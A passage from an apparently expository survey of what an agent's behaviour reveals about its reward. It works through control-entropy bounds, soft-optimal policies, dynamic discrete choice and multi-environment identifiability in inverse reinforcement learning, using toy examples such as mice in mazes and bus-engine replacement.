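B has to cover every starting distribution because the states in which a controller takes action a may be distributed differently from the states as a whole. *Proof Explained* illustrates this with a system whose state is one of the 32 strings of five binary digits. The action is also a string. If it matches the state, the system moves to 00000, and otherwise it moves to one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the initial state is equally likely to be either of two strings. A controller that observes which one it is can remove the 1 bit of entropy. The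 best blind controller matches the state only half the time, so the entropy rises to about 3.48 bits. One observed bit therefore makes a difference of almost 3.5 bits from this starting distribution. The theorem still holds, because B is defined over all starting distributions. If the initial string were certain, a blind controller could always match it, so B is 0, and the observing controller removes the 1 bit that the bound allows.

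An observer can also use the inequality to infer a controller's information from its results. If the controller removes more than B bits, its action must carry at least the excess in information about the state. This minimum can be far below the true amount. In a milder version of the game, a mismatch leaves the string unchanged, and B is 1 bit. Suppose the controller observes the first four digits and always gives 1 as the fifth. When all 32 strings are equally likely, it removes 2.17 bits, so the observer can infer at least 1.17 bits of information, but the true amount is 4 bits. If the observer starts the system only from strings that end in 1, the controller removes 4 bits and the inferred minimum rises to 3.

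How much entropy a controller removes also depends on how it uses its information. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that tries to bring a position to zero using a noisy sensor. If the position and the sensor's error follow bell curves of equal width, each reading gives half a bit of information about the position. Moving the position back by the full reading removes no entropy, because the sensor's error replaces the original uncertainty, but moving it back by half the reading removes half a bit, as much as the reading provides.

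In a chaotic system, B can be negative. If even the least disruptive action doubles the width of the region in which the state might lie, it adds 1 bit of entropy per step. The controller then needs at least 1 bit of information per step to keep the entropy from rising.

### Information about the state and about the dynamics

I(S; A) measures only information about the present state, such as whether the lamp is on. The theorem takes the transition probabilities, such as what the switch does, as given.

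Suppose the lamp has two buttons, one that flips it and one that does nothing, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be the one that flips it. The controller is designed for the actual wiring and always leaves the lamp off. An observer who learns the wiring and then sees one press can tell whether the lamp was on, which is 1 bit about the state. If someone turns the lamp on or off at random before the next press, that press provides another bit. An observer who doesn't know the wiring at first, but sees which button the controller presses in each state, learns 1 bit about the dynamics. The policy doesn't reveal whether the lamp is on now, and seeing it again adds no information.

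An observer also cannot tell from the removal of entropy that a controller suits the dynamics. If the wiring were reversed, the same controller would leave a lit lamp alone and turn a dark one on, so the lamp would always end up lit. The controller would still remove 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. To infer the wiring from the policy, the observer has to know whether the controller's goal is a lit lamp or a dark one.

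The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed in control theory in the 1970s, does concern dynamics. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, describes it as the rigorous counterpart of Conant and Ashby's claim. In a linear system, a controller that robustly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate them. To cancel a steady hum, for example, it needs an internal oscillator of the same frequency. The principle covers the source of the disturbances but does not establish how much a policy reveals about the environment as a whole.

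Ruffini's own theorem treats the world and the regulator as computer programs, so the information they share can include the world's rules. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world's output, and let M be the information the two programs share. Given the output, the probability of any one pair of programs is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). So when Δ is large, each pair that shares little information is unlikely, but a large number of such pairs could still be likely in total.

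*Proof Explained* lists as an open question whether Touchette and Lloyd's theorem has a version for the dynamics. Harwood and colleagues later measured this kind of information for agents that maximise reward over many steps.

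## 1994 to 2021: what choices with some randomness reveal

A mouse that prefers yellow boxes may still open a blue one now and then, unlike Ng and Russell's perfect optimiser. If the mouse does so less often when it has more to lose, an observer can infer the size of the loss from how often it opens blue boxes.

The usual model of such an agent is the soft-optimal policy. At every step, the agent receives its reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, and it maximises the expected total. λ, often called the temperature, sets how much reward the agent will give up to stay unpredictable. Entropy is measured here with natural logarithms, written ln, so one bit of entropy adds about 0.69λ to the bonus.

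In state s, the agent picks the probabilities π(a | s) that maximise

Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − λ Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This requires Q(s, a) − λ ln π(a | s) to be the same number for every action. The expression above is the average of that number over the actions, so the number is the maximum itself, which is the state's value V(s). Solving for the policy gives

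π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ], where V(s) = λ ln Σₐ exp[Q(s, a)/λ]

As before, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, but the values now include the entropy bonuses. When an observer compares two actions in the same state, V(s) cancels:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ ln [π(a | s)/π(b | s)]

Suppose the mouse opens yellow boxes with probability 0.731 and blue ones with probability 0.269. The ratio is about 2.72, whose natural logarithm is about 1, so at a temperature λ of 1 the yellow box is better by 1. Probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119 would imply a gap of 2. The observer has to know the temperature, because at λ = 2 the first pair would also imply a gap of 2. As λ falls towards zero, the agent becomes a perfect optimiser and the frequencies no longer reveal the size of the gap.

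In the earlier three-state example, action a leads from state 1 to state 2, action b leads to state 3, and the agent then stays where it is. If rewards depend only on the state, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1, the gap in value between the two actions is 9(r₂ − r₃). If the agent chooses a in 73.1% of runs, r₂ − r₃ must be 1/9. A perfect optimiser's choice of a would show only that r₂ is at least r₃. Large gaps are still hard to measure in practice. If r₂ − r₃ is 1, the agent chooses b about once in 8,100 runs.

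A constant reward also no longer explains every behaviour. A soft-optimal agent with a constant reward maximises only entropy, so it takes all actions equally often, and any other behaviour rules out a constant reward.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists reached these results first, in studies of people who decide each year whether to stay in education, change jobs or retire. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the person always picks the best alternative. The payoff of each alternative includes a random shock, such as an unusually bad week at work, that only the person can see, so the choices look partly random to the economist.

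Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is also a Gumbel variable. If the shocks have unit scale and mean zero, the expected payoff of the best alternative is ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and the probability that alternative a is the best is exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b). These are the formulas for a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1. An observer therefore cannot tell from any record of states and actions whether an agent randomises on purpose or responds to hidden shocks of this kind.

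The gap we infer from a choice frequency depends on the shape of the shock distribution. If the agent chooses one action over another 73.1% of the time, the gap is 1 under Gumbel shocks and 1.12 under normal shocks with the same variance. If it chooses an action only once in a thousand choices, the gap is 6.9 under Gumbel shocks and 5.6 under normal shocks.

In 1994 the economist John Rust showed that choices in these models generally do not determine the utilities behind them. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed that, to recover the utilities, an economist must also fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and both the present utility and the future value of one reference alternative. However these are fixed, exactly one set of utilities for the other alternatives fits the data. This is true even with a discount factor of zero,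 so a model of people who ignore the future can fit their choices perfectly.

Once the economist has fixed the discount factor and the shocks, and if work is the reference alternative, the data determine the difference in value between two plans. One plan is to choose retirement now and work next year, the other is to choose work in both years, and both continue optimally afterwards. If the economist has good reason to believe that this difference is the same in two states, that equality will usually determine the discount factor too.

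Kang shows how a reference action with a known reward in every state fixes all the other rewards. Call the action a₀, and write E[V(s′) | s, a] for the expected value of the next state after action a. Rearranging the soft-optimal formula for a₀ gives

V(s) = R(s, a₀) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − λ ln π(a₀ | s)

The observer knows every term in this equation except V. The equation has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent with only one action, and it has exactly one solution. After solving for V, the observer can compute the reward of any other action from how often the agent takes it.

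Rust's best-known application was replacing bus engines, where the reference action is to replace the engine and its reward is minus the cost. In a toy version, an engine is either new or worn. Keeping it leads to a worn engine in the next period, and replacing it leads to a new one. Suppose the company replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of worn ones, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. If a replacement always costs 3, the equation gives values of −6.97 for a new engine and −8.58 for a worn one. The reward for keeping the engine is then 0.65 if it is new and −1.55 if it is worn, a difference of 2.2.

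Suppose the company can resell a nearly new engine, so that replacing it costs only 1. The same behaviour then implies rewards of 4.45 and 0.25, a difference of 4.2. Kang calls the reference action a normalisation, not a restriction, because it rules out no preferences over states and actions. An error in the reward assumed for that action is harmless if it is the same in every state, since it shifts all rewards equally. Here the error varies between states, so it distorts the differences between the inferred rewards, and it can't be detected from the behaviour.

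### Every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that remain possible. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is exactly one reward under which the policy is soft-optimal and v is its value function:

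R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a]

Half of the proof just rearranges two equations. If π is soft-optimal and v is its value function, then λ ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s), and Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[v(s′) | s, a]. Solving for R gives the formula, so no other reward is possible for this π and v.

It remains to show that an agent with this reward really has the value function v, whatever v one picked. Let V be the agent's actual value function, and let g(s) = [V(s) − v(s)]/λ. Substituting the reward into the formula for V gives

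exp g(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(γ E[g(s′) | s, a])

Let M be the largest value of g. The expected value of g in the next state cannot exceed M, so every exponential on the right is at most exp(γM), and so is their weighted average. In the state where g equals M, this gives M ≤ γM, and because γ is below 1, M cannot be positive. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the smallest value of g cannot be negative. So g is zero in every state and V equals v. Substituting R and v into the formula for a soft-optimal policy gives π, which completes the proof.

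Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The reward consists of nm numbers. The policy has m probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so only n(m − 1) of them are independent. This leaves n numbers free, which are the values of v. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer has 80 equations for 100 unknowns.

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for a perfect optimiser, with −λ ln π(a | s) in place of the unknown loss L(s, a). The frequencies with which the agent chooses its actions now reveal the 80 losses that could not be learned from a perfect optimiser, and only the 20 state values are still unknown. Any two rewards that fit the behaviour differ by potential shaping. If the mouse came to value water a thousand times more, it would now choose the empty bowl much less often, whereas a perfect optimiser could behave exactly as before.

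This result depends on the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that potential shaping may no longer be the only ambiguity if the agent maximises a different bonus or has to respect safety constraints. Some bonuses lead an agent to never take sufficiently bad actions, so the observer learns that those actions are bad enough to avoid, but not how bad they are.

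### Reward now or reward later

The n free numbers remain because a policy depends only on the sum of each action's immediate reward and its future value. Suppose a mouse with a temperature of 1 takes the left of two tunnels 73.1% of the time. The left tunnel may contain a crumb worth 1, or both tunnels may be empty and the left one may lead to a room whose value is higher by 1/γ. Both explanations give the same Q values and so the same frequencies. If someone swapped the rooms at the ends of the tunnels, the mouse would still favour the left tunnel if it wanted the crumb, but would switch to the right if it wanted the room.

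Setting v to zero in the formula gives the reward λ ln π(a | s). An agent with this reward has a value of zero in every state, because its entropy bonus cancels its losses on average. It has no reason to plan ahead, yet it acts the same way as the observed agent, which may be planning far ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly assume a short-sighted agent like this.

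More data from the same agent in the same environment is not enough to identify its reward. An observer can identify it by also watching the agent act with a different discount factor or in a different environment. Without such observations, the observer has to know something about the form of the reward or about the agent's task.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the observer knows that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Two actions in the same state then have the same immediate reward, and any difference in their frequencies must come from the future:

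λ ln [π(a | s)/π(b | s)] = γ (E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, b])

This gives n(m − 1) equations for the n values of v. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 80 equations for 20 unknowns, so for most policies they have no solution. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward on states alone fits the policy if and only if a solution exists, so an observer can test the assumption.

A solution may still not be unique. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. Because the agent's choices have no effect on its future, it takes all actions equally often whatever the states are worth, so the observer learns nothing about the reward.

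With deterministic transitions, an observer can check whether the solution is unique by linking any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same starting state. The agent's choice at that starting state shows how the values of the two linked states compare. If the links connect all the states, directly or through others, the observer can compare the values of all the states and recover the reward up to a constant. Otherwise, some comparisons are missing. Cao and colleagues show that the same test works for random transitions if, in each state, the agent has as many independent actions as there are possible next states.

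In the three-state example, the agent's choice links states 2 and 3, but no action leads to state 1, so r₁ remains unknown. If the agent had an extra action that let it stay in state 1, that would link state 1 to the other two and determine all three rewards up to a constant.

A less obvious failure occurs on a ring of six squares that alternate between black and white. A mouse that must move one square left or right at each step always chooses between two squares of the same colour. An observer can work out which white squares the mouse prefers, but not whether it likes white squares more than black ones, because the mouse lands on white every second step whatever it chooses. Letting the mouse stay where it is would solve the problem.

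In 2017 Fu, Luo and Levine used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to try to separate reward from future value. The algorithm trains a classifier to tell an expert's transitions from a learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that, with deterministic transitions, perfect training recovers only ln π(a | s), which the observer could estimate by counting actions. The split gives the true reward only if that reward depends on the state alone and links like those above connect all the states.

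### A known deadline

A deadline can also separate immediate from future reward, provided the agent knows when it is and the reward function does not change over time. At the last step, the agent's choices reflect only immediate rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and λ is 1, and the mouse takes each tunnel half the time when it has one step left but takes the left one 73.1% of the time when it has two. Since the mouse is indifferent at the last step, the two tunnels must give the same immediate reward. Its preference one step earlier must therefore come from the rooms they lead to. With one step left, being in the left room must be worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11, more than being in the right one.

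An agent without a deadline has the same n(m − 1) independent action probabilities at every step, but an agent with a deadline has a new set for each remaining step, and the observer needs to see many runs to estimate them. The steps near the deadline are usually the most useful, because with discounting the policy barely changes from one step to the next when the deadline is far away.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues proved when this works in deterministic environments. In these environments, with λ = 1 and no discounting, a soft-optimal agent follows each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. The observer can therefore calculate the difference between the total rewards of two paths with the same starting point from how often the agent follows each. Each total is a sum of rewards for single state-action pairs, so finding these rewards means solving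 a system of linear equations, with one equation per path.

The equations have a unique solution, up to a constant, only if the paths differ enough in what they visit. On the ring where the mouse has to keep moving, all paths of a given length from a given square visit white equally often. Adding 1 to the reward on every white square would therefore raise the total for each of these paths by the same amount and leave the mouse's behaviour unchanged. If the mouse can stay put, some paths spend longer on white than others, so the observer can detect the change.

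Kim and colleagues show that if the agent can get from any state to any other, the observer can recover the reward, given a long enough deadline, if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. The ring fails this condition because all its cycles have even length. One state where the agent can stay put is enough to meet it, because staying put is a cycle of length 1. They therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

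Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to tasks with a known final reward. The choices at the last step show how the rewards of the actions in each state differ, so only one unknown remains for each of the n states. For each sequence of actions from the starting state, the observer lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The rank condition requires n of these lists to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the agent could also be in any of the states at the last step, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank condition holds.

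They illustrate the condition with three states, A, B and C. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it can only go to A, and from C only to B. With seven steps and no discounting, the path ABABABA visits the three states 4, 3 and 0 times, ABACBAB visits them 3, 3 and 1 times, and ACBACBA visits them 3, 2 and 2 times. These three lists are linearly independent, so seven steps are enough here.

Magnac and Thesmar reached a different result because they allowed utility to change from year to year. They found that knowing the value of every state at a final date falls far short of determining people's utilities. Each extra year brings new choice probabilities but also new unknown utilities, so more years of data don't determine the utilities. In Kim's and Cao's results, the same reward has to explain the choices at every step. An economist who uses a retirement date to infer what people value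 must therefore assume that people's tastes do not change as they approach retirement.

### From finite lists to continuous states

All these proofs assume finitely many states and actions, but a car's position and steering angle vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the description of the possible rewards to such cases, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that may differ between steps. Two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus a change that affects only state-action pairs the agent has zero probability of visiting. For example, changing the reward at one exact steering angle has no effect on behaviour, because the driver has zero probability of choosing that angle.

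The paper shows that the set of pairs with zero probability does not depend on the unknown reward. Whatever its reward, a soft-optimal agent takes every available action with positive probability, so the unvisited pairs are always the same.

The paper also bounds how quickly an observer can learn the part of the reward that behaviour reveals. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This measure of error ignores any change in the weights that leaves the agent's behaviour the same, because demonstrations give no information about such changes.

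## 2016 to 2022: watching the same agent in several environments

An observer who has learned all that one environment can reveal about an agent's reward can still move the agent to another environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh asked how much of the ambiguity about the reward this can remove. They assumed that the agent optimises perfectly and that its reward depends only on the state.

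Suppose a mouse on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square with cheese and stays there. It may care only about the cheese, or it may also like a shiny object on its path. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls so that the cheese lies in one direction and the object in the other. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the mouse collects a square's reward at every step it spends there. If the object is 4 steps away, the cheese is 11 steps away, and the mouse goes to the object and stays, then the object is worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as the cheese. If the mouse chooses the cheese when the cheese is 10 steps away and the object is still 4, the object is worth at most 0.8⁶, or 26%, as much. A single choice shows only which option is better, but observing choices at several distances narrows down the ratio between the two rewards.

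### What no experiment can settle

Two rewards on the same set of states are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Amin and Singh prove that this holds exactly when multiplying one reward by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent. Every non-constant reward has exactly one equivalent with minimum 0 and maximum 1, which serves as its standard form.

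Rewards with different standard forms are not equivalent. Suppose two agents agree on the best and worst states, but another state is worth 0.4 to one agent and 0.6 to the other. The experimenter lets each agent either stay in that state forever or take a gamble with equal chances of ending up in the best state or the worst one forever. The gamble is worth 0.5 per step on average, so the agent that values the state at 0.4 gambles and the other stays. If the agents disagree about which state is best or worst, a direct choice between two states tells them apart.

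Amin and Singh call ambiguity between equivalent rewards representational, and all other ambiguity experimental. Watching the agent in other environments can reduce only experimental ambiguity. They regard representational ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. That is fair for a single agent, but this ambiguity matters when comparing agents, because no experiment of this type can show whether one mouse wants cheese more than another does.

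Experiments can never rule out a constant reward, so Amin and Singh require a method to find a reward equivalent to the true one only when the true reward is not constant. If it is constant, they accept any answer.

### An experimenter with full control

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities and sees the agent's whole policy in each experiment. The experimenter starts by pairing off the states and giving the agent two actions, staying put or moving to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays, its current state is worth at least as much as the other one. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 20 states, five experiments are enough, as the candidates fall to 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1. The same experiments can also find the worst state among those eliminated in the first round,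 because the two sets of candidates no longer overlap after that round.

Next, the experimenter makes the best and worst states permanent and offers the agent a choice in every other state. The agent can stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. In standard form the gamble is worth p per step, so the agent takes it if p exceeds the reward of its present state. For a state with a reward of 0.7, the search begins like this:

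| Chance of the best state | Agent's choice | Reward must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | stay | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | gamble | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | stay | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | stay | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 0.71875 | gamble | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

Each experiment halves the range, and after the sixth, the midpoint is within 0.01 of the true reward. The experimenter can offer a different gamble in each state, so the search runs on all 18 remaining states at once. For 20 states, 11 experiments determine the whole reward, in standard form, to within 0.01. In general, the number of experiments grows in proportion to log(n/ε), where ε is the largest error the experimenter will accept. Doubling the number of states adds one experiment.

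### An experimenter who can only move walls

Few experimenters can choose the probability that a mouse moves from one corner of a maze to another, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who has to pick from a fixed list of environments. Each new policy adds its own set of Ng and Russell's inequalities, and the experimenter must decide which environment to try next.

Their rule is greedy. For each environment on the list, the experimenter calculates the smallest volume of the feasible set that the agent's policy could rule out, then picks the environment where this volume is largest. Experiments have diminishing returns because an experiment run late in the series rules out only rewards that it would also have ruled out earlier.

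Suppose the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a volume V with k experiments. At each step, some environment is then guaranteed to close at least 1/k of the remaining gap to V, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−B/k), where B is the number of experiments so far. If the best strategy needs 10 experiments, the greedy rule needs at most 47 to rule out at least 99% of that volume. A feasible set with a small volume can still leave a lot to learn, because it may be very thin but long in one direction, which leaves some comparison between states very uncertain.

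Amin and Singh tested the rule in 2016 on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They used a discount factor of 0.8 and measured error as the largest difference between the estimated and true reward of any square. Every method chose a single reward from the feasible set using a version of Ng and Russell's rule, which favours large margins and sparse rewards.

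With only one maze, the best result across 100 mazes and several strengths of the sparsity penalty had an error of more than 5. An observer who guessed 5 for every square without watching the agent would have had an error of 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an average error of 0.27, while the better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97, which the greedy rule reached after 16 mazes. The difference matters because an error of 1 is enough to miss one of the smaller rewards completely. In practice the greedy rule was approximate, since it compared only ten random mazes in each round and estimated volumes from samples. The true rewards were also sparse, which suited the penalty that all the methods shared.

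### Adding a known reward

An experimenter can also add a known reward to the agent's own, instead of changing the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who has the same private reward across a series of tasks. Each task adds its own reward, which the learner knows, and the person always maximises the sum of the two. For example, a driver might value courtesy in every task, while one particular task rewards parallel parking.

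The known reward provides a unit of measurement. If a driver would box in a neighbour's car for a task reward of 0.5 but not for 0.25, the driver's dislike of doing so lies between those numbers. Two private rewards lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant, so the scale is no longer ambiguous.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs only one environment. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state, whose reward is zero by convention. The learner varies the task reward for staying and runs a binary search for the private reward of every state at once. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. The learner doesn't have to find the best and worst states first, because it varies the task reward instead of using gambles.

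Amin and colleagues also let someone else choose the tasks, possibly to make the learner fail. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains the true reward, and acts as if the reward were at its centre. A mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner then switches to the smallest ellipsoid that contains that half, and this new ellipsoid always has a smaller volume than the old one.

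The ellipsoid can't shrink forever, because the learner never discards rewards very close to the true one. This limits the number of mistakes to a multiple of n² log(n/ε). With 20 states and an ε of 0.01, the limit is about 5,700, compared with seven demonstrations for a learner that chooses its own tasks. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a hostile opponent can force a number of mistakes proportional to n log(1/ε) by asking about one state at a time, always at the midpoint of what the learner still considers possible.

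A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the reward. If the learner faces the same task every time, it copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing further. But Amin and colleagues show that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the learner's estimate is within ε of the true reward in every state.

### Two soft-optimal policies

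A soft-optimal agent reveals more in each environment than a perfect optimiser. Cao and colleagues proved that two of a soft-optimal agent's policies are typically enough to determine its reward up to a constant, if the environments or the discount factors differ in the right way.

A mouse chooses between two tunnels using a softmax rule with a temperature of 1. The left tunnel's immediate reward is higher by r, its reward one step later is higher by g, and after that both routes are the same. With a discount factor of γ, the difference between the two action values is r + γg. If γ is 0.9 and the mouse goes left 73.1% of the time, then r + 0.9g = 1, but an observer can't determine r or g from this equation alone. If a less patient mouse with the same rewards and a γ of 0.4 goes left 62.2% of the time, then r + 0.4g = 0.5. Together, the equations give g = 1 and r = 0.1.

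The general proof works in the same way. As the previous section showed, a soft-optimal policy and its value function together determine the reward. Let π₁ and v₁ be the policy and value function in one setting, and π₂ and v₂ those in the other. Both pairs must give the same reward, so for every state and action

λ ln [π₁(a | s)/π₂(a | s)] = (v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′) | s, a]) − (v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′) | s, a])

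where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two sets of transition probabilities. The observer knows the left-hand side. This gives nm linear equations in 2n unknowns, or 100 equations in 40 unknowns for 20 states and 5 actions. The equations can never determine all the unknowns, because adding a constant to the reward raises both value functions without changing either policy.

Cao and colleagues call the two settings value-distinguishing if this is the only freedom left. One checks this by replacing the left-hand side with zero and looking for solutions. Any non-constant solution gives a change in the reward that is potential shaping in both settings, so it alters neither policy. If the only solutions are constant, the observer can solve for v₁ up to a constant and then calculate the reward. If the original equations have no solution, the two agents can't have the same reward.

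In a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to one policy with a discount factor of 0.95. This reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was far from the true reward. When they added a policy with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, so observing the agent in any number of such environments cannot rule out shaping.

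### Settings that do not differ enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao's condition into a test that a computer can run. With n states and m actions, the coefficients of the equations form a matrix with nm rows and 2n columns. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. A similar test works for three or more agents.

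Changing only the discount factor is not always enough. Rolland and colleagues show that it works under the same condition that lets an observer recover a state-only reward from a single policy. It therefore fails on the ring of alternating black and white squares, where a mouse that must keep moving lands on white every second step whatever its discount factor.

Some rewards stay hidden in every environment. If the mouse can't affect the weather, it can't act on a preference for sunny days, so no number of experiments will reveal one. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the other variables. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm can't influence market fluctuations. The observer can still learn whether the mouse likes cheese more when the sun is out, because that preference affects its choices.

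Even when the rank is high enough, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the recovered rewards. Suppose the two mice at the tunnels have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89. They should go left 73.1% and 72.9% of the time. If the observer records the second figure as 72.5%, the equations give g ≈ 3.1 and r ≈ −1.8 instead of 1 and 0.1, so the immediate reward has the wrong sign. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, how much such errors matter depends on the ratio between the matrix's largest and second-smallest singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. The ratio uses the second-smallest because the smallest is always zero, due to the constants.

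Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more drastic example. An agent receives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the only other state. Its actions have no effect in the first environment, and in the second a single action has a slight effect in a single state. The two environments pass the rank test however slight that effect is. But the agent has so little influence that it acts almost at random in both, and the opposite reward explains its behaviour nearly as well as the true reward. In an environment where actions matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward would seek out the state that gives 0.

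Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. In each environment, the changes to the reward that do not affect the policy form a flat space of n dimensions. Two such spaces always share the constants. The second principal angle between them measures how close they are to sharing another direction, and it is zero exactly when the rank test fails. They prove a bound on the loss in any new environment that is inversely proportional to the squared sine of half this angle, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In their simulations on a windy grid, one agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger and the learned reward more useful under a south wind.

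### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer may not need the full reward to predict what the agent will do in another environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with two agents' policies gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if watching an agent there would reveal nothing new about the reward. This too is a condition on ranks, so an observer who knows the third environment's transition probabilities can check it without visiting that environment.

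They tried this on a grid where the wind changes at random and pushes the agent. The agent can't control the wind, so the reward can't be fully recovered. But after four agents had each faced a different mix of winds, a fifth added nothing, and the learned reward gave the right policy under a new mix. In a model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity, the rank was 552, below the required 799. Data from two levels of volatility were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a much higher level. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and investment, they could recover it exactly.

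A reward learned in one environment does not always work in another, even when the reverse is true. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids that differ only in layout. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first.

Researchers are still working on how to choose informative environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects them adaptively, as Amin and Singh's greedy rule does, but gives no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives such a guarantee for soft-optimal agents. Its method first cycles through all the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one where the most remains to be learned. In the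 worst available environment, the loss from using the learned reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In environments outside the available set, some loss may remain however many demonstrations are collected.

On sets of 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial cycle performed as well after 20 demonstrations as the method of taking the mazes in turn did after 100, although the guarantee doesn't cover this version. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An agent that can't reach a goal wanders evenly over the open squares, and Villin and colleagues point out that this shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

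## 2022 to 2024: what each kind of data leaves open, and when it matters

An observer who cannot run more experiments has to accept whatever ambiguity the data leave. How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues point out that each source of data and each use of a reward divides the possible rewards into cells. For an engineer who only wants an optimal policy, two rewards with the same optimal policies share a cell. The data are good enough for a use if every cell of the data lies inside one cell of the use, because any reward consistent with the data will then give the right result.

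For example, a keeper may know only which of three foods a mouse likes best. The keeper can serve the mouse its favourite, because that food has the highest reward under every reward function that fits this knowledge. When the favourite runs out, the keeper can't tell which of the other two foods is the better substitute, because some of these reward functions give one a higher reward and some give the other a higher reward.

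### Optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell's observer could never rule out a constant reward, because an action the agent never took might have been just as good as the one it did take. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes every optimal action with some probability, so any action it never takes must be worse. They prove that such a policy determines the reward up to an optimality-preserving transformation. A reward R₂ is a transformation of this kind of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state and action,

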